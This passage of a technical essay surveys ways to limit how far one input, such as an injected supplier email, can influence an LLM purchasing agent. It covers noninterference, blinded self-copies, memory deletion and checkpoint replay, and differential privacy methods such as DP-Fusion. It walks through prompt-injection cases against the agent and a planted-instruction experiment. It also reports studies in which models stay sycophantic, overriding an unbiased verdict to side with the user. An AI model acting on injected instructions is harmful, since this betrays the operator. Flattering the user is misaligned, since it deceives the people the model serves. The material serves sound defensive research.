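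All of these comparisons allow the real model to do whatever the reference does. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model copies it too, so near access-freeness allows the real model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor, and allowing it seems fair. It is less fair if the "safe" model learned the poem from an anthology that nobody removed from its training data. The same problem affects the retrained models used as references in unlearning. Cohen also cites a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that a defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. This is another case of the pre-emption problem, where the other source is the backup cause.

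For agents, a careless plan has the same effect. If the purchasing agent's plan sends the company's maximum budget to any supplier who asks for a quote form, an injected instruction can extract the budget and still pass the check. Dongol holds that the weakness is in the plan and that people should fix it there. But the theorem assumes a trustworthy planner, and if a language model writes the plan, it also sets the standard for judging the agent.

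Improving the reference can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a plan sends a secret to an attacker by design, and an injected instruction makes the agent leak it through a web request as well. The agent is relatively secure because the reference also leaks the secret. If the monitor then blocks the planned message but not the web request, the reference no longer leaks and the agent fails, even though the attacker has one fewer route to the secret.

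Dongol's partial remedy is to limit what the reference agent may disclose. If the reference agent's observable behaviour depends on no secret except the calendar, and the deployed agent is relatively secure, then the deployed agent reveals no other secret either. Someone still has to decide that the agent may disclose the calendar, which brings back a release rule, but they can check that rule on the reference agent without considering injected instructions.

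## Removing the input from the context, or telling the model to ignore it

An operator who has neither a proof nor a reference agent can still tell the model to ignore the email, show the model a cleaned copy alongside the original, or run the model on a context that never contained the email. People easily confuse these measures, but only the last removes the email from the computation. The other two leave the original text in the context, where it can still change the output probabilities.

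### Deciding as if one did not know

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared these measures on decisions about people. They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions from an earlier dataset, such as whether to approve a loan, where "yes" always favours the person. They wrote each decision with every combination of two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded prompt for each decision that omits race and gender and calls the person "they".

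A language model had written each version in the earlier dataset separately, so the versions differed in more than race and gender. For example, 60-year-old army recruits were described as "young", "old" or "elderly", depending on their race and gender. Christian and Mazor used one fixed template per decision, so that only race, gender and the matching grammar changed.

They measured each answer by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. The purchasing agent's shift from 0.60 to 0.70 is 0.44 logits, the unit of log-odds. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer.

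| What the model got besides race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "If you didn't know" race and gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy in the same context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

With no instruction, the typical shift would move a probability of 0.50 to 0.79 for Qwen and 0.98 for GPT-4.1. Every instruction increased the shift, and asking the models what they would have decided without the information increased it most. Giving the model a correct redacted copy and asking it to imagine that it had never seen the original didn't help either.

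Logits exaggerate changes near certainty. Raising a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 is a change of 2.3 logits, but a total variation distance of only 0.0009. The table therefore doesn't show how often a yes would have become a no.

Most of the instructions helped by a more familiar measure, the average gap between groups. With the redacted copy, race and gender also no longer significantly improved a statistical prediction of the answers. An instruction can shrink the gap between groups while moving each answer further from the blinded one. Suppose the blinded answer has log-odds of 0. Without an instruction, the model gives women +0.5 and men −0.5, so the gap is 1 and each answer is 0.5 from the blinded one. With an instruction, it gives everyone +3, so the gap is 0 but each answer is 3 from the blinded one. Something like this happened with Qwen, which became much more likely to say yes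 when asked what it would have decided without the information.

In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits without an instruction, but favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits when asked to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

Part of the extra distance may come from the instructions, since the blinded prompts apparently contained only the plain question and any added sentence can change an answer. A noninterference test would put the same instruction in both prompts and vary only race and gender. The model that gives everyone +3 could pass such a test if the instruction alone adds 3.

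### Later models, and what success would look like

Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, so newer models may follow such instructions better. Tests on some later models measure something simpler, whether a model can still state a fact it was told to forget. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gave gpt-5-nano facts about invented authors and then asked it to forget some of them. Its accuracy on questions about the facts it was asked to forget rose from 89 to 95 percent, possibly because the request quotes the fact and so puts a second, more recent copy in the context. On invented personal facts, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98.5 percent.

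An instruction to ignore an input can look effective because the test is too easy. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did not reveal the "forgotten" information when asked one question phrased as a task, but revealed it every time under a set of six probing questions. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of instruction on Qwen3-8B and found that it did not work reliably as contexts grew to 32,000 tokens.

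A model unaffected by X should mention it as often as it would if the prompt had left X out, so complete silence about X is the wrong target. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models named a concept in 48.3 percent of texts when the prompt asked for it, in 10 percent when the prompt didn't mention it, and never when the prompt forbade it. The target in this case would be 10 percent. The paper also found that texts written under the ban, though they never named the concept, were slightly closer in meaning to it than texts from prompts that left it out.

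An operator also cannot rely on the model's own report of whether it ignored the email. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) proposes a test for words whose removal changes the output even though the model predicts that it would not.

### Calling a blinded copy

A model cannot forget an input, but it can send a question to a copy of itself that has not received it. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool that submits a prompt to a fresh copy of the model and returns the answer. The models rarely used the tool unprompted. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 percent. Both models almost never used it when told not to discriminate.

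Many of the prompts the models wrote for the copy were not properly blinded. Under the "ignore" instruction, GPT-4.1's calls never stated race or gender outright, but 33 percent used a gendered pronoun. Qwen's calls used one 78 percent of the time and stated the gender explicitly 16 percent of the time. Some calls left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

The researchers therefore supplied correctly redacted calls and examined how the models used the replies. Both models mostly repeated the copy's answer. Their final answers were closer to the blinded answers than when they were given no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

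The copy's answer cannot depend on race or gender that its prompt does not reveal. The final answer still can, because the model that gives it has read the original. Suppose the purchasing agent's blinded copy picks B with probability 0.60. The agent repeats the copy's choice 98 percent of the time if it is B, and 90 percent of the time if it is A. The agent then picks B with probability

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.628.

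The email's influence falls from 0.10 to 0.028. It falls to zero if the program places whatever order the copy chose, without asking the agent that read the email. (Some methods based on differential privacy instead mix outputs produced with and without the input, which limits its influence.)

Christian and Mazor's second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and always included both parties' accounts in full. They varied only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side", which gave 240 prompts. Labelling an account as the user's own shifted the answer towards it by 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. No instruction reduced Qwen's shift below 11 logits. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 favoured the other party by 5.94 logits.

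For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D's side". Access to its answer reduced the sycophancy far more than instructions did, but some remained. Qwen accepted the copy's verdict in 94 percent of cases when it favoured the user and 89 percent when it didn't, and GPT-4.1 did so in 83 and 76 percent. (The overall figure given for Qwen, 85 percent, lies below both of its parts, so at least one of the three is probably an error.)

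Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they saw the unbiased answer and overrode it. The overrides show that the label still influenced the answer, but they are weaker evidence of intent, since a model that averaged the copy's verdict with its own leaning toward the user would also accept favourable verdicts more often. The log is useful to an operator because it records the call, the reply and any override.

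### When removal is exact

Running the agent without the email gives exact non-influence if nothing the agent keeps came from a computation that used the email. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, prove a version of this for agents that write their own memories. Their program records as a memory's parents everything in the model's context when the model wrote it. The descendants of X are the memories that have X as a parent, their own descendants, and so on. Everything that is not X or a descendant of X is then independent of what X said:

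1. By assumption, the other inputs from outside are independent of X.
2. A memory that doesn't descend from X has no parent that is X or descends from X.
3. Going through the memories in the order of their creation, each such memory therefore depends only on parents that are independent of X, on the weights and on the random numbers. So it is independent of X too.

The same reasoning applies to the agent's next output if its context contains only such memories. The program only has to record which text it put into each context, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals, but an outsider has to trust that record.

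The assumption in step 1 can fail for an agent that acts. If the email prompts the agent to write to B, and B's salesperson replies, the reply looks like a new input from outside even though X caused it. The program would have to record the agent's message as a parent of the reply.

X can also influence an output whose context doesn't include it, through earlier messages that X affected. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, the model sees only the last five messages. The user mentions living in Paris in message 1, and message 8 still reveals the city, because the model saw message 1 when it wrote message 4, and saw message 4 when it wrote message 8. Tracking such chains works better than searching for messages that resemble the deleted one. To delete as thoroughly as tracking did, a search had to remove so many messages that accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100 to 25.8 percent.

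Tracking can also require deleting many memories, because one message can contribute to many of them. If an operator deletes a random fraction p of messages, a memory written from f messages survives with probability (1 − p)^f. With p = 0.01, that is 96 percent for four messages and 37 percent for 100. Ameur and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write memories of ten long conversations. Deleting 1 percent of the messages erased 73 percent of the memories if the model summarized whole sessions and reread old summaries, but 3.8 percent if it read four messages at a time.

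They also planted 71 secrets and checked what someone who stole all the files and current keys could recover after deletion. Destroying only the encryption keys of the original messages left 67 secrets exposed. When the model summarized whole sessions, recording only the three most similar items in the context as parents still left the topics of 13 secrets exposed. Recording the entire context as parents left none exposed.

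### Carriers that outlast the email

Deleting Monday's email leaves the purchasing agent's note "B is reliable" in place, and perhaps also a plan to ask B for a quote first. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) lists cached outputs and saved skills and procedures as other things that can remain after their source is deleted. Yao and colleagues found that deleting the stored memory record left leakage exactly as high as doing nothing, because the running session still held text derived from it.

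A carrier need not contain any recognizable trace of X. When Yao and colleagues removed the source text but kept the model's own summary, the agent still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80 percent of episodes without writing the string that the test searched for. Removing most of the carriers also guarantees very little, because one remaining sentence can pass on the email's whole influence.

The email's influence can also persist in the key-value cache. To save time, servers use this cache to store vectors for each token the model has processed. Each token's vectors depend on every token before it, so the vectors for everything after the email reflect it. Li and colleagues found that deleting the email's own vectors and reusing the others can fail completely. Only recomputing everything after the deleted text is exact. Their faster method replaces the deleted text's vectors with trained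 ones meant to offset the text's effects. It matched recomputation on a synthetic retrieval task but was less accurate on questions about long documents and on choosing tools, where recomputation took 2.9 to 10.7 times as long.

The same mechanism makes corrections unreliable. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) gave models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the odds of later predicting the withdrawn value (here, Thursday) over the correct one were 1.8 to 10 times as high as with a prompt that mentioned Thursday for a different event. In six of the nine, the effect persisted even when later text could not attend to the original statement, because the positions after the statement already carried information from it.

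X can also return from outside the context. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports that coding agents fetched deleted content again, while they fetched retained content no more often than usual. A purchasing agent could likewise reopen an email that the operator removed from its context but not from its inbox. The email's influence can also return through a person, such as a manager who reads the agent's summary and then writes "go with the reliable one". Ohrimenko's system does not track dependencies between user messages.

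Removing an input can leave a visible gap that still gives the model information. A line such as "email from supplier removed" reveals that a supplier wrote, and a missing number in a list of messages can do the same. The email's arrival may then influence the model even though its wording does not. In the scheme of Ameur and colleagues, someone who inspects the storage can still see that a deleted item existed and how many memories came from it.

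By contrast, a model can still infer a fact after a message stating it is deleted, without any influence from that message. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory designs with four models from 2026, using 456 secrets hidden in long conversations where other messages implied each secret without stating it. After the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it were deleted, the models could still work out 85 to 99 percent of the secrets from the remaining evidence. A person who wants a secret forgotten would call this a failure, but it doesn't violate non-influence with respect to the deleted message, because the other messages would have been there anyway.

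### Going back to a checkpoint

To delete X after the agent has used it, an operator has to find every carrier, and overlooking one loses the guarantee that X has no influence. To restore a copy of the agent saved before X arrived, the operator only has to know when X arrived. Nothing in that copy can have come from X, because X had not yet entered the system. An operator who is unsure of the time can pick an earlier checkpoint and lose some work.

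Yao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They write the agent's state after step t, including its notes, plans and cache, as

R(t) = F(R(t − 1), o(t)),

where o(t) is what the agent observes at that step and F covers both the model and the program around it. If X first arrives at step τ, the real run and the counterfactual run have the same state up to step τ − 1. Restoring that state and replaying the later observations without X then gives exactly the state that the agent would have reached. For a run of T steps, this takes T − τ + 1 steps of replay. If the email arrives at step 90 of 100, the operator replays 11 steps instead of all 100. No exact method can do better in the worst case, unless it can tell which parts of the later state X left untouched.

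The theorem has three assumptions. Decoding must be deterministic or reuse the same random numbers, although a replay with new random numbers still gives the right distribution. The replayed observations must be the ones the agent would have received without X. The agent must not have taken any external action that the operator cannot undo. For example, restoring the agent's state doesn't cancel an order it has already placed with B.

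In tests on three small models, replay was indistinguishable from a full restart and recomputed up to nine times fewer tokens. The checkpoint has to include the agent's files and notes, not just the conversation. To remove the email from the conversation alone, a programmer can fork the conversation before the email and discard the fork afterwards, or clear the conversation, as Garby and colleagues allow in LLMbda.

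### When the agent chooses what to delete

Suppose the purchasing agent reads each supplier email and, because it already leans towards B, deletes those that recommend A. It removes them completely, along with all their carriers. It picks B with probability 0.70 after an email recommending B and 0.60 after no email. Say the probability would be 0.50 if it kept an email recommending A.

| Email recommends | Keep every email | Delete every email | Delete only emails for A |
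|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average, if both are equally common | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

On a day when an email for A arrives, the agent chooses as it would have without the email. A test of only the deleted emails would show no influence. But the email's content still determines whether the agent keeps it, so the probability of B depends on the email and noninterference fails. Keeping emails selectively also raises the average to 0.65, which is higher than the average from keeping or deleting all of them.

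An empty inbox can also reveal what a deleted email said. Suppose emails arrive on 80 percent of days, half of them recommend A, and the agent deletes those. The inbox is then empty on 60 percent of days, and on two thirds of those days an email recommending A had arrived. Anyone who knows the agent's rule, including a later call to the model, can infer from an empty inbox that such an email probably arrived. Similarly, a variable that a program leaves unchanged can reveal a secret condition.

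Some real systems choose what to forget based on its content. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes one that takes emotional salience into account, and *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) mentions MemAct, which is trained by reinforcement learning to choose which parts of its context to delete. Forgetting this way may well improve an agent's work, but it doesn't make the agent independent of what it deleted.

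The remedy is to decide what to delete without reading X, for example by deleting all mail from outside the company or restoring a checkpoint after every such email. Deleting only the emails that a security filter flags does not qualify, because the filter's decision depends on the text. The filter may still stop many attacks, but an attacker can keep rewriting an email until it gets through.

### What the weights already contain

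Changing the context does not remove what the model learned in training. If the training data included an article praising B, the agent may favour B even with an empty inbox, and so may its blinded copy, which has the same weights. An email can also affect a model's weights later, if the company trains that model on the agent's logs. Deleting the email from the agent's memory then does not change the trained model, and removing the email's influence requires machine unlearning.

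## Differential privacy: a limit on how far the input can shift the output

A company might want its purchasing agent to learn from 1,000 customer reviews without letting any single review decide an order. Noninterference rules this out, because if no single review can ever change the output, all 1,000 together can't either. Differential privacy allows each review some influence and sets a numerical limit on it. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the idea in 2006, though *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) mentions that their paper did not yet use the name.

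### Epsilon and delta

An agent is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of inputs D and D′ that differ in one unit, and for any set S of outputs,

P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given D′) + δ.

The unit may be an email, a review or everything from one sender, and "absent" is one of its possible values. The limit holds in both directions because D and D′ can swap places, so if ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) point out in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that this equality is noninterference applied to each unit.

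The purchasing agent picks B with probability 0.70 with the email and 0.60 without it, so the email lowers the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.30. If δ is zero, ε must be at least ln(0.70/0.60), or 0.15, to cover the choice of B, and at least ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29, to cover the choice of A. It may have to be higher than 0.29, since it must also cover every other email and every other order.

The same two distributions also satisfy other pairs of ε and δ, so an ε reported without its δ means little. If ε is zero, δ must be at least 0.10, which is the total variation distance. If ε is 0.10, a δ of about 0.07 is enough.

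The table shows what different values of ε allow one email to do when δ is zero.

| ε | Highest chance of B, if it is 0.60 without the email | Highest chance of a forbidden payment, if it is one in a million without the email |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 0.95 | 7.4 in a million |
| 10 | 0.99998 | 2.2 percent |

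Because ε limits a ratio of probabilities, it protects better against rare disasters than against shifts in an ordinary choice. At ε = 2, an email can nearly determine which supplier gets the order, but it is very unlikely to cause a payment that the agent would almost never have made otherwise.

A deterministic agent can satisfy a meaningful version of differential privacy only by satisfying noninterference. If even one email switches the agent's choice from A to B, the probability of B rises from 0 to 1. No finite ε allows that increase unless δ is 1, and every agent satisfies the definition when δ is 1.

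Suppose an agent rolls dice before each order and, with probability δ, does exactly what the email says, even if that means sending the company's money abroad. Otherwise it ignores the email. The agent is (0, δ)-differentially private because the email changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, give a similar example of a program that nearly always outputs 0 but reveals which database it holds with probability δ. OpenDP, a project that builds privacy software, points out in its lecture slides that publishing one randomly chosen record out of n is (0, 1/n)-differentially private, and recommends a δ far below 1/n, ideally around 2⁻⁵⁰.

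With a δ of 0.001, an agent that places 1,000 orders a day could obey a stranger completely about once a day. This δ would also outweigh the figures in the last column of the table, because a one-in-a-million payment could happen once in a thousand runs whatever ε was.

### Many copies and many steps

Twenty emails can have far more influence than one. Each changed email can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so the limit for k emails is e^(kε). If ε is 0.1, one email can raise a probability by a factor of 1.1, and 20 emails by a factor of 7.4. The allowance δ grows faster than the number of emails, because each further change multiplies what the earlier ones added. For 20 emails, it is about 61 times the original δ. According to the OpenDP slides, the largest group that still gets useful protection is around 1/ε units, or ten emails here.

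The agent can likewise learn from 1,000 reviews because the limit on their combined influence is too loose to restrict anything. But a dishonest supplier can exploit this loose limit by sending the same message under many names. The company can prevent this by applying the limit to a larger unit, such as all mail from outside, but that also limits honest suppliers' combined influence.

The bound also weakens each time the agent uses the email. According to *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), k uses with the same ε and δ satisfy the definition with kε and kδ, even if each use depends on the results of earlier ones. A hundred orders at ε = 0.1 thus give ε = 10. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a better bound for long sequences, in exchange for a small extra allowance δ̃:

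kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̃)).

When δ̃ is one in a million, the total ε for the hundred orders is at most about 6.3. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath later found the tightest bound that holds for every such sequence.

Suppose that ε is zero and δ is 0.01 at each of 100 steps. As long as the runs with and without the email still match, their random numbers can be paired so that the next step matches with probability at least 0.99. The probability that all 100 steps match is then at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. (Adding up the δs gives 1, which guarantees nothing.) The email may therefore be more likely than not to change the run, even with a δ of only 1 percent at each step.

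Steps that use only earlier outputs, and not the email itself, don't raise the limit on the email's influence. If the agent writes the note "B is reliable" under a limit of ε = 0.1, later orders based on the note stay within that limit, as long as the agent never rereads the email. The operator doesn't have to trace how the note is used later to keep the guarantee.

### Ada, Byron and what the output reveals

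Differential privacy limits how much a piece of data can affect the output. Readers often think it limits what the output reveals about a person, which is a stronger property. Tschantz and colleagues explain the difference with a survey about a genetic disease, in which Ada and her son Byron both take part. A program counts the participants who report the disease and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. Changing one answer changes the count by at most 1, which, with this noise, changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

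If Ada's genes had been different, though, Byron might have inherited different genes, and both answers could have changed. The count could then move by 2, so the factor could be e^(2ε). The survey limits the effect of Ada's answer to ε, but her condition may have twice that effect because it can change both answers. Tschantz and colleagues use McSherry's distinction between secrets from Ada, which she volunteers and the guarantee covers, and secrets about her, which it does not always cover.

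Several earlier papers concluded that differential privacy tacitly assumes either that data points are independent or that the adversary already knows everyone's data but one person's. One of those assumptions is needed if we only observe Ada's answer, because Byron's tends to vary with it, but neither is needed if we intervene on her answer alone. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a program is ε-differentially private if and only if, for every population, setting one data point to a different value changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Medical researchers call this ratio of probabilities a relative risk. Datta and colleagues include a special value for a missing entry, so the same intervention also covers Ada's decision to stay out of the survey.

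The email the purchasing agent received is like Ada's answer, and a sales campaign behind the email is like her condition. An order for B may reveal a lot about the campaign even if the email had no effect. If the salesperson who wrote the email also answers the agent's questions about delivery, the sales pitch can affect the order through those answers too, and a limit on the email's influence doesn't cover them.

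### Training a model with noise

A training run uses its data many thousands of times, so the limits add up quickly. The usual method, noisy gradient descent, keeps the total down as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch, including each training example with the same small probability.
2. For each example in the batch, it computes the gradient, which is the change to the weights that would best improve the model's prediction of that example. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length.
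3. It adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that fixed length.
4. It adjusts the weights by the noisy sum and starts again.

Step 2 limits how much one example can change the sum, and step 3 masks changes of that size. The random batches also help, because any given example is absent from most training steps.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way from the start. Training took 100,000 steps, with batches averaging 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. If the 13 trillion tokens of training data filled such sequences, each sequence entered about four batches. The resulting guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

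The protected unit is one of these sequences, not a document, a person or a fact. A sequence may hold several short documents or a piece of a long one. Google's program could also draw the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it did so fewer than three times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For seven copies, the general group bound gives ε = 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. If 50 websites had reprinted an article praising supplier B, the guarantee would give no useful limit on the article's influence on the model's choice of supplier.

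The noise made the model much weaker. It correctly answered 11.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 percent for a Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0 percent for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. It also lists less stable training, much larger batches and higher computing costs as effects of the noise.

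In return, the model showed no sign of memorizing its training data. When Google gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it never produced the next 50, even approximately. All the Gemma models trained without noise sometimes did. This test detects only copied text, so it would miss a faint preference for a supplier, which the guarantee does limit.

VaultGemma still seems to be the standard example of a model with private pretraining, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) uses it as one. Recent work focuses more on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines, and Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presents the workflow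 for companies with their own data. The guarantee from private fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data, so if the original model learned from the web to favour B, the guarantee places no limit on that preference.

### Mixing the answers with and without the email

Private training does nothing about an email that arrives after training has ended. For text in the context, Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, run the model both with and without the private text and blend the two sets of probabilities. The operator first divides the context into a public part and one or more private groups, such as names and dates, and sets a limit for each group. The algorithm then writes its answer one token at a time:

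1. It starts with an empty answer and repeats the remaining steps until it reaches the maximum length.
2. It runs the model on the request, the public text and the answer so far, and gets a probability for every possible next token. Underscores fill the places of the private words, so that their number stays the same.
3. For each private group, it runs the model again with that group's words restored. With m groups, each token thus takes m + 1 runs of the model, which can happen in parallel.
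4. For each group, it mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving a weight λ to the private run and 1 − λ to the public run. It chooses the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within the group's limit.
5. It averages the mixtures of all the groups, draws the next token from the average and adds it to the answer.

Step 4 measures the distance between two distributions P and Q as the larger of their two Rényi divergences of order 2, ln Σ P²/Q and ln Σ Q²/P. This distance never falls as λ rises, so the program can find the right λ by bisection.

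For the purchasing agent, the email is the only group and the choice of supplier is one token. The divergence between the runs with and without the email is 0.047. Thareja and colleagues tested limits from 0.01 to 0.10. With a limit of 0.01, λ is about 0.48, and the agent picks B with probability 0.648 instead of 0.70. With a limit of 0.10, λ is 1 and the email keeps its full influence.

The answer so far may already reflect the private words, so from the second token on, even the "public" run is not free of them. A theorem covers this by adding up the cost of every token. For an answer of T tokens,

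ε = T × ln((m − 1)/m + e^(4β)/m) + ln(1/δ),

where β is half the limit on the divergence. Thareja and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which makes the last term 6.9. The formula therefore gives an ε of 6.9 even when β is zero and the private words have no influence whatever. For answers of up to 900 tokens, the values of ε ranged from 16 to 66.

These guarantees are very weak, since e¹⁶ is about 8.9 million. Thareja and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B paraphrase court cases while protecting details such as names and dates, then ran attacks that tried to pick the true details from five candidates. The attacks were much less successful than the theorem allows. Perplexity measures how badly the output probabilities predict the original document, and a perfect score is 1.

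| Method | Perplexity | Success of the best of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Paraphrase of a redacted document | 1.46 | 29.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.459 | 27.3% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 1.426 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, an earlier private method, at its most private usable setting | 8.44 | 28.7% |

DP-Fusion is far better than the earlier method but hardly differs from redaction. At the looser limit, it recovers about 8 percent of what redaction loses, measured by perplexity. When GPT-4o-mini judged which paraphrase kept more information, it chose DP-Fusion over redaction 56 percent of the time at that limit and 45 percent at the stricter one. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit for documents with more private words. Even when the model had seen only the redacted document, the attacker beat the 20 percent expected from guessing,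 probably because the rest of a court case gives clues to the missing names. Limiting the influence of the names themselves cannot prevent this, as in the Ada and Byron example.

The guarantee covers only words marked as private. In the experiments, people marked the words by hand, and an off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9 percent of the private words in the same cases. Newer taggers exist, including one OpenAI released in April 2026, but the guarantee does not limit the influence of any word they miss. The analysis also assumes that each private word belongs to exactly one group and that one group reveals nothing about another, which is doubtful for a name and an address in the same file.

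Marking is easier when the aim is to stop strangers' instructions, because the program knows which text came from outside and can mark all of it. Thareja and colleagues planted an instruction in one of several retrieved passages. It worked at least 90 percent of the time on undefended models and never under DP-Fusion at the three limits they report. One of these limits was 1.0, ten times looser than any in the court cases. Even that limit would keep a token that starts with a one-in-a-million chance from rising above about one in 760, so a planted instruction that depends on very unusual words would still be unlikely to work. But the limit would barely weaken an email that recommends B, because the agent often chooses B anyway.

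### Limiting scores, and adding noise to the words

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) limits how far private texts can shift a model's scores before those scores become probabilities. It generates new text in the style of B private reference texts, such as hospital discharge notes. For every possible next token, it computes how much each reference raises or lowers the score compared with a run without references. It caps the size of each difference at a fixed value C, then adds the average of the capped differences to the score from the run without references. One reference can therefore move any score by at most C/B. Earlier methods capped the whole score, most of which reflects general knowledge of the language and needs no protection.

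The protected unit is one whole reference. For a text of T tokens at temperature τ, the privacy loss in a related measure is TC²/(2B²τ²), so it rises in proportion to the text's length and falls with the square of B, the number of references. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, one reference can move each score in a 500-token text by less than 0.08. In a single choice between two suppliers, that would raise the probability of choosing supplier B from 0.60 to at most 0.64.

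Many samplers consider only the k tokens with the highest scores, which can also break the guarantee. A private text could push a token into the top k and raise its probability from zero, and no finite ε bounds that increase. Vinod and colleagues prevent this by choosing the candidate tokens from the public scores alone, with a margin wide enough to include any token that a private text could have pushed into the top k.

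On hospital notes, the method scored about 71 to 74 percent on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text, using 8 to 16 runs of the model per token. The best earlier method scored 70 to 72 percent using 64 to 128 runs. But the model scored 68.6 percent without any private notes, so most of the quality at ε = 10 comes from the model's earlier training.

Both methods take a lot of computation when texts are long. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) reports a method for contexts of up to 1.8 million tokens. A program on the user's computer adds noise to each word's embedding and replaces the word with the one whose embedding is now nearest. An outside model, trained by reinforcement learning to handle the noise, reads the altered text in chunks and keeps a running summary. At the middle privacy setting, the model answered 75.8 percent of questions correctly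 with 7,000 tokens of context and 59.4 percent with 1.8 million. The best alternative scored 18.0 percent at 1.8 million tokens.

The ε values in these tests, from 6 to 8, mean something different from DP-Fusion's because the factor between two texts is e^(εd), where d is the distance between their embeddings. A swap of two similar words therefore gets much more protection than a swap of unrelated ones. The guarantee covers only what the outside provider sees. The user's program then uses the clean text to restore original words in the answer, so the private text can affect the final answer without limit. This suits someone who wants to hide documents from a provider, but a company that wants to limit an email's influence on its orders would have to leave out the restoration step.

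### Who can check the number

A proof can establish ε and δ for every pair of inputs at once. DP-Fusion's proof holds regardless of how the model behaves, because the program measures the model's probabilities at each token and enforces the limit itself. The operator needs access to those probabilities, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services do not.

The code may still differ from the algorithm in the proof, so *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) tests differential privacy libraries. *JAX-Privacy* explains that a correct implementation needs all the parts of a training program to fit together closely, but that most training libraries keep them separate, which makes the code hard to write and audit.

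Auditors look for faults by attacking the system. They choose a set of data and one extra example, called a canary. For each trial they toss a coin to decide whether to include the canary, run the system, and guess from the output how the coin fell. If the system is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the guesses can be only so good. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives the two limits:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR) and ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ)/FNR).

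In trials with the canary, TPR is the share of "present" guesses by the auditor and FNR is the share of "absent" guesses. FPR and TNR are the corresponding shares in trials without the canary. Suppose the auditor of the purchasing agent guesses that the email was present whenever the agent picks B. Then TPR is 0.70, FPR is 0.60, TNR is 0.40 and FNR is 0.30. With δ = 0, the second formula gives 0.29, the same figure as before.

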